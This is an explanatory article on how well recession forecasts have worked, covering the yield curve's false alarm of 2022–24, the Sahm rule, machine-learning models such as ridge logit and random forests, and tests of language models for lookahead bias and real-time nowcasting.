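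One failure doesn't show that the 71% probability was wrong, because an event with a 71% chance of happening doesn't happen 29% of the time. But the model also gave probabilities above 50% for most months from January 2024 to September 2025, and the economy wasn't in recession in any of them. Those forecasts all came from the same inversion, so they don't count as 20 separate failures. The model has had so few independent tests that it is hard to say how much these misses should lower confidence in it.

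The Sahm rule also gave a false alarm in August 2024. Unemployment averaged 4.13% from May to July, 0.53 percentage points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6%. That increase was just above the threshold, and the signal contributed to a sharp fall in share prices. Sahm herself said the country was probably not in a recession. Unemployment had risen largely because more people, many of them immigrants, had started looking for work, while layoffs remained low.

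In September 2024 the ten-year rate rose above the two-year rate again. Some investors see the end of an inversion as the real danger signal, because the curve often returns to normal shortly before a recession. The economist Menzie Chinn tested this in Econbrowser (2025), using ten-year and three-month rates since 1960, and found that the first month after an inversion had almost no power to predict recessions. Its pseudo-R² was at most about 0.023, where 0 means no better than always giving the average probability and 1 means perfect prediction.

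### Why did the signals fail?

The simplest explanation for the inversion is that investors expected inflation to fall and the Federal Reserve to cut rates in response, without a recession, which is what happened. The probit model produces the same recession probability whether the curve inverts because investors expect lower inflation or because they expect a recession.

Another explanation is that higher interest rates did less damage than usual. Most homeowners had fixed their mortgages at very low rates, and many businesses had done the same with their debt in 2020 and 2021, according to U.S. Bank. A family that borrowed $300,000 for 30 years at 3% pays about $1,265 a month. At 7% it would pay about $2,000, but only people taking out new loans paid that rate.

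Campbell Harvey, the Duke University professor who discovered the yield curve's predictive power in the 1980s, has conceded that its signal may have been a false alarm. Government spending helped the economy, and ArcaMax reports that Harvey called the amount historically unusual. The article also mentions the investment boom in artificial intelligence and the healthy finances of households and companies.

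All of these explanations are plausible, and people could see most of the facts behind them at the time. But people also had plausible reasons to ignore the curve in 2006, when ignoring it was a mistake.

### Would debt payments have prevented the false alarm?

Chinn and Laurent Ferrara tested several explanations in their 2026 paper *Missing Recessions*, which Chinn summarizes in Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026). The term spread alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.33 with data up to 2019, but only 0.26 with later data included.

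They then added other variables to the longer data:

- An estimate of the term premium made little difference, which counts against the idea that an unusual premium had distorted the signal.
- Expected changes in unemployment barely improved the overall fit. In a version that also used the Federal Reserve's own interest rate, they lowered the probability for 2024 to below 40%, the cut-off for an alarm, but that version missed the recession of 2008–09.
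- The debt service ratio, which is the share of income that goes to interest and repayments on debt, raised the pseudo-R² to 0.57. This version caught the recessions of 1990–91 and 2008–09 without a false alarm.

The debt service ratio fits the explanation about fixed mortgages. If borrowers have locked in low rates, higher interest rates invert the yield curve but add little to their payments, so a recession is less likely.

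Chinn and Ferrara already knew that no recession had come, so their result could be luck. If economists try ten irrelevant variables, and each has an independent 20% chance of removing the false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With a handful of recessions in the data, a variable can easily fit them all and still fail to predict the next one.

Two facts weaken this objection. First, the debt service ratio wasn't invented to explain the missing recession. Claudio Borio and co-authors had proposed it as a recession indicator before the pandemic, and Chinn and Ferrara had already tested it in their 2024 paper, along with financial conditions and foreign term spreads. Second, a version of the model that uses only data from before 2020 identifies the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 and predicts neither the pandemic recession nor one in 2024. Someone who had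 chosen this model in 2019 would have avoided the false alarm, although nothing at the time made it the obvious choice.

In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* (2026), Chen estimated models for eight countries with data through 2021 and used them to forecast 2022 to early 2026. Adding the debt service ratio made the forecasts more accurate in the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and Sweden, but less accurate in France, Germany and Japan. The German result counts against Chinn and Ferrara's finding that the ratio explained the missing recession there too. The two results may differ because the studies use different data and dates.

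Chen's test for the United States is easier to pass than it appears, because no recession occurred in the test period. The test scores each forecast by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a recession and 0 for no recession. Lower scores are better. With no recession, a forecast of 70% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, so any variable that lowered the probability would have improved the score, even if it had nothing to do with recessions. The next recession will be a harder test for the debt service ratio, because the ratio will have to signal a recession as well as avoid false alarms.

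### The odds after the tariffs of 2025

In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced the highest American tariffs in about a century, and recession forecasts returned. JPMorgan put the probability of a recession at 60%. Estimates from the yield curve varied widely, even among economists using similar data.

Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) gives two estimates, as of April 15, of the chance that a recession would start within a year. A standard model based on a term spread put it at 51%. A second model, which also used the difference between the three-month rate and its three-year average, put it at 75%.

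Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov, who made these estimates, also calculated how uncertain the estimates were. They reshuffled the historical data 999 times, keeping the typical relationships between interest rates, and re-estimated the models each time. The 68% range was 39% to 64% for the first model and 67% to 82% for the second. The ranges don't overlap, so the choice of model mattered more than the uncertainty within either one. In June, the New York Fed's published model put the probability of a recession a year later at only 28.7%. That model estimates something slightly different, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

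Other signals were also negative. Angry Bear's *Rethinking the long leading indicators* (2026) reports that all four measures it compares were below zero between December 2024 and May 2025, a pattern that had usually appeared about a year before a recession. Advisor Perspectives reported that inflation-adjusted consumer spending had fallen over the six months to June 2025 and that job growth was close to zero by the end of the year. It argued that this would be another false alarm, and no recession had come by June 2026.

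Forecasters became less worried about a recession in late 2025. The Philadelphia Fed (2025) reported that SPF panelists in November saw a 22.9% chance that output was falling in the current quarter, down from 29.6% in the previous survey. Economists in Bankrate's survey lowered their odds of a recession from 39% to 28% over about the same period.

### The outlook at the end of 2026

By late 2026 hardly anyone expected a recession soon. Output had grown at an annual rate of more than 2% in every quarter of the year. BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% and later raised that figure. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, summarizes the SPF's forecast as continued growth with a low probability that output would fall. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, puts the average forecast for growth in 2027 at 2.2%.

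In the *Financial Times* and Booth School survey published in December 2026, the most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the economists thought a collapse in spending on artificial intelligence was the most likely cause. Four years earlier, most economists in the same survey had expected a recession within about a year.

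Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics also expects strong growth in 2027 but thinks the boom is creating the conditions for a painful recession later. Pringle reports that Pearce points to the debt behind investment in artificial intelligence, weak hiring by small firms and the government's limited room to borrow more. Pearce doesn't say when the recession will come, so it will be hard to judge whether his warning was right.

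The indicators also gave no warning of recession. The Sahm measure was 0.00 in September and October, which means only that unemployment had not begun to rise. The New York Fed's yield-curve model put the probability of recession in October 2027 at 12.4%. The United States has spent about 13% of the months since 1945 in recession, so the yield curve implied an ordinary level of risk.

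## Have machine learning and language models improved recession forecasts?

The yield-curve model and the Sahm rule each apply a fixed formula to one or two figures. Machine-learning methods search many figures for combinations that preceded past recessions, and language models can also read the news. In retrospective tests, some machine-learning methods did better than professional forecasters around 2008, but they didn't predict the recession of 2020. Language models have matched professionals at estimating current figures, but nobody has been able to test them on a new American recession.

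### Many variables and few recessions

The United States has had eight recessions since 1969, lasting 85 months in total. Those months give a machine learning model less information than 85 independent examples would, because months in the same recession resemble each other.

The more variables economists try, the more will match these few recessions by luck. If they tried 75 useless signals, each switched on at random in half of all months, about five would be on before each of four recessions.

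*Can Machine Learning Catch Economic Recessions Using Economic and Market Sentiments?* (Tehranian, 2023) started with 75 variables and covered 1986 to mid-2022, a period with four recessions. An algorithm narrowed the list, and the final 12 variables included Mexican consumer prices and the price of alcoholic drinks. The algorithm used data from the whole period, including the recessions the models were then supposed to predict, so a good score is weak evidence that the method would have worked at the time.

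### Penalised logit models

A logit model turns indicators into a probability, much like the probit model that the New York Fed uses for the yield curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a recession, the x's are the indicators, and the b's are coefficients set to fit past recessions as closely as possible. With few recessions, the fit can be too close. Suppose an indicator was +1 in all four recession months on record and −1 in all four other months. A larger coefficient always fits these eight months better, so the coefficient grows without limit, and the model gives a 100% probability of recession the next time the indicator is +1.

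A penalised logit model subtracts a penalty for large coefficients from its measure of fit. In the ridge version, the penalty is a number λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With λ = 1, the coefficient in the example is about 1.04 and the probability is 74%. The lasso version uses the coefficients' absolute values instead of their squares, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those indicators.

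In *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession*, Chung (2023) tested these models on 25 indicators, including GDP, share prices, housing investment and the term spread. Chung re-estimated them every month from November 2006 to October 2021, using only the figures and NBER announcements available at the time. The first estimates had 2.6 recession months per indicator, while earlier research recommends at least ten.

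The test period contains 20 recession months and 160 others. The counts below are calculated from Chung's published rates.

| Months ahead | Ordinary logit: recession months caught | Ordinary logit: false alarms | Ridge: recession months caught | Ridge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26 | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 36 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 9 | 18 | 11 | 21 |

The ridge model correctly predicted, one month ahead, 17 of the 18 months of the 2007–09 recession but neither of the two recession months in 2020. Chung concludes that the 2007–09 recession was largely predictable in real time and that the 2020 recession was not predictable at all.

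"Largely predictable" is a fair description one month ahead, but for most of those 17 forecasts, the model only had to predict that an existing recession would continue. Such forecasts would still have been useful in 2008, well before NBER announced that a recession had begun. A year ahead, the ridge model identified barely half of the recession months, about two-thirds of its alarms were false, and it was hardly better than the ordinary logit.

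The lasso results suggest why. For forecasts a year ahead, 25 indicators were available, but the lasso model kept the term spread in all 180 monthly estimates and almost never used anything else. That made it close to the old yield-curve model, so it would presumably have given the same false alarm in 2022–24, after Chung's test ended.

Chung used real-time data, but selected the indicators and compared five kinds of model already knowing about both recessions. Nobody in 2006 could have known that ridge would do best.

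### Random forests

A decision tree sorts past quarters into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether short-term interest rates were above 5% and whether share prices had fallen. Its forecast is the average growth that followed the past quarters in the same group as the current one. A tree can therefore account for conditions whose effects depend on each other, such as high debt that does harm only when interest rates are also high.

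A single decision tree easily fits noise. A random forest builds hundreds of trees and averages their forecasts. Each tree is built from a random sample of past quarters and considers a random subset of the variables at each split. Averaging removes much of the noise but can't add recessions to the data. If high debt and high interest rates occurred together before only one recession, every tree that uses this combination relies on that one case.

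Paul Ormerod argued in 2000 that growth figures were close to random noise. Nyman and Ormerod (2016), in *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, later used random forests with data on interest rates, share prices and private debt to forecast US growth from 1990 to 2016. They reported that a forecaster could have predicted, six quarters in advance, a serious downturn in early 2009.

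That claim looks doubtful. As they describe the procedure, they trained each forest on GDP figures up to the quarter before the one it was used to forecast. The model that forecast early 2009 had therefore been trained on data from the crash in late 2008, which a forecaster working six quarters earlier could not have had. This may be why the forecasts turned negative just one quarter after the crash.

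Nyman and Ormerod seem to avoid the problem in a later paper, *Understanding the Great Recession Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), by training each forest only on growth up to the date of the forecast. They made forecasts four quarters ahead. The table shows both sets of forecasts, at annual rates, with actual growth from BEA's third estimate.

| Quarter | Actual growth | Forecast four quarters earlier (2020 paper) | Forecast six quarters earlier (2016 paper) |
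|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2008 | −0.5% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Fourth of 2008 | −6.3% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| First of 2009 | −5.5% | −2.5% | −2.6% |
| Second of 2009 | −0.7% | −3.1% | −3.6% |
| Third of 2009 | 2.2% | −2.5% | −1.9% |
| Fourth of 2009 | 5.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The four-quarter forecasts missed the worst quarter and showed the recession lasting one quarter too long. The first negative forecast also used data from early 2008, when the recession had already begun. It would still have been a much better warning than professional forecasters gave that spring.

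Over the 83 quarters from 1990 to 2010, the forest's forecasts accounted for about 24% of the variation in growth, while the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) accounted for almost none. The two researchers say that their earlier paper found a similar advantage for 1990–2017. An ordinary regression on the same variables accounted for only 3%, so the trees' ability to find combinations of variables seems to have mattered. Before the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, the forest forecast weak growth, somewhat late, but no fall in output. It raised no false alarms, but one quarter ahead it was no better than the SPF.

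The data were close to real-time. Interest rates and share prices are not revised, and Nyman and Ormerod used estimates for recent debt figures that a forecaster would not yet have had. They also kept the software's default settings and chose their variables from theory, but they made that choice after 2008, when it was widely known that private debt had mattered. Without the two debt variables, the forest accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

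### Machine learning in 2020

An ordinary random forest could not have forecast the size of the 2020 collapse, whatever data it was given. It forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so its forecasts can't fall outside the range of those outcomes. In the second quarter of 2020, US output fell more than three times as fast as in any quarter from 1970 to 2019.

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, studied this problem using monthly British data to forecast one to three months ahead. They found machine learning promising in the pandemic, particularly methods that combine trees with a linear equation, which can extrapolate beyond the range of the data. Extrapolation can also go wrong, as when the one-variable linear model forecast a further fall for the third quarter of 2020.

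Their study is better evidence about which methods worked best during the pandemic than about what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. They do not seem to have used real-time data, they identified the best methods after seeing the results, and their data contained only one earlier recession.

More recent methods have not improved GDP forecasts much. *LGB+* (2026) compares several machine-learning methods with the SPF for forecasts one, two and four quarters ahead, and the gains for GDP were modest. One of its test periods, from 2007 to 2019, covers 51 quarters and only one recession. Survey forecasters still have an advantage when a change in policy alters how the economy behaves.

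### Language models have already read about 2008

Language models are hard to test on the downturns of 2008 and 2020 if their training text describes what happened. Suppose an economist gives the newspapers of December 2007 to a model trained on text through 2024 and asks it to forecast growth in 2008. The training text includes many accounts of the crash, so a correct forecast could come from a sound reading of the newspapers or from memory, and the economist can't tell which.

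One remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date, but Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) show in *Fake Date Tests* that it is hard to know whether this has worked. They gave a model called Kimi-K2 a few economic figures from 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked it to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006. The model forecast 5.0%, which matched the actual rate of 5%, and justified its forecast by citing the Fed's behaviour in the 1990s.

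In their test, they repeat the same question many times with the same figures but change the stated date to one long after the model's release. The date should not affect the forecasts of a model that uses only the figures and its older knowledge, but it affected the forecasts of every model they tested.

Removing the dates doesn't help much either. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a model called gpt-6-luna received undated economic figures for each of 147 months and named the exact month in 81% of the queries.

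Language models' recall does seem to end when their training data end. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured recall in one model whose training data ran to December 2023, and the measure fell to almost zero in 2024.

But a model that has memorized an outcome doesn't necessarily use it in a forecast. In the experiment with undated figures, the model's mistakes about the past did not carry over into its forecasts of consumer confidence. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) compared a GPT model's expectations with the SPF and argued that memorization did not explain the match. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) found correlations of 0.40 to 0.47 between another model's growth forecasts and the SPF's. A model that matched the SPF perfectly would also have missed the recession of 2007–09, so this agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

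### Models trained only on older text

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by training a separate model for each year, using only text written before that year. ChronoGPT is one such family of models, with training cutoffs in every year from 1999 to 2024. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared it with seven ordinary models released in 2024.

In the first test, each model was given only the name of a quarter and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. Random guessing would rank a strong quarter above a weak one half the time. The ordinary models did so 66% to 83% of the time over 100 quarters. But some models that could not have memorised most of the answers reached 64%, apparently because they ranked quarters higher in periods when growth was generally strong. Comparing the ordinary models with random guessing would therefore overstate how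 much they had memorised.

The three researchers then gave the models Federal Reserve statements and minutes, and used the output to nowcast GDP on 150 dates covering 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024. Neither kind of model reliably improved on the SPF, GDPNow or the New York Fed's nowcast. The ordinary models' errors were at most 3.4% smaller than ChronoGPT's. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more, so it may have missed a small benefit from memory.

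The test also excluded the second and third quarters of 2020, so it provides almost no evidence about recessions. Giving the news of 2007 to the ChronoGPT version whose training data ends in 2006, then asking it about 2008, would be a fairer test than using a current model. But ChronoGPT has only about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Eliseev and Seleznev point out that date-limited models are far smaller than leading ones, so a failure would show little about what the best models can do.

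### A test on figures not yet published

The strongest models can be tested fairly on figures that haven't been published yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models search the web and estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official figures came out. The releases ran from December 2025 to May 2026.

Each model's score measures how well its estimates would have predicted the stock market's reaction to the official figure. A score of 0 matches the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.004, about the same as the consensus, and the other three scored slightly below zero. The models did better than the consensus on production and housing but worse on consumer demand and inflation.

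In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues also tried a team of agents in which one checked another's work. The team scored 0.020, compared with −0.080 for the same model used alone. Its estimates stayed closer to the consensus, and when they differed from it, they were more often right about the direction.

The evidence on GDP is thin. In simulated betting on growth, three of the four models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast would have. GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets in one GDP round, but a single official figure settled them all, so they amount to one test. The main test covered only two quarters, included no forecasts for later quarters, and did not compare the models with the SPF. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

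### Waiting for a recession

The last American recession ended in April 2020, before any of these language models existed, so live tests can only show how well the models estimate ordinary months. Over six months, GPT-5's estimates were as good as those of professionals. Nobody yet knows whether a language model would forecast an American recession, or how many false alarms it would give for each recession it correctly predicted.

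Testing language models' forecasts on the next 20 American recessions would take about 140 years at the rate since 1969. But An and colleagues counted 34 recessions in 63 countries between 2010 and 2014, or about seven a year. If researchers recorded the models' forecasts for as many countries, they could have 20 recessions to test them on in about three years. Some of those recessions would share a cause, so they would provide fewer than 20 independent tests.
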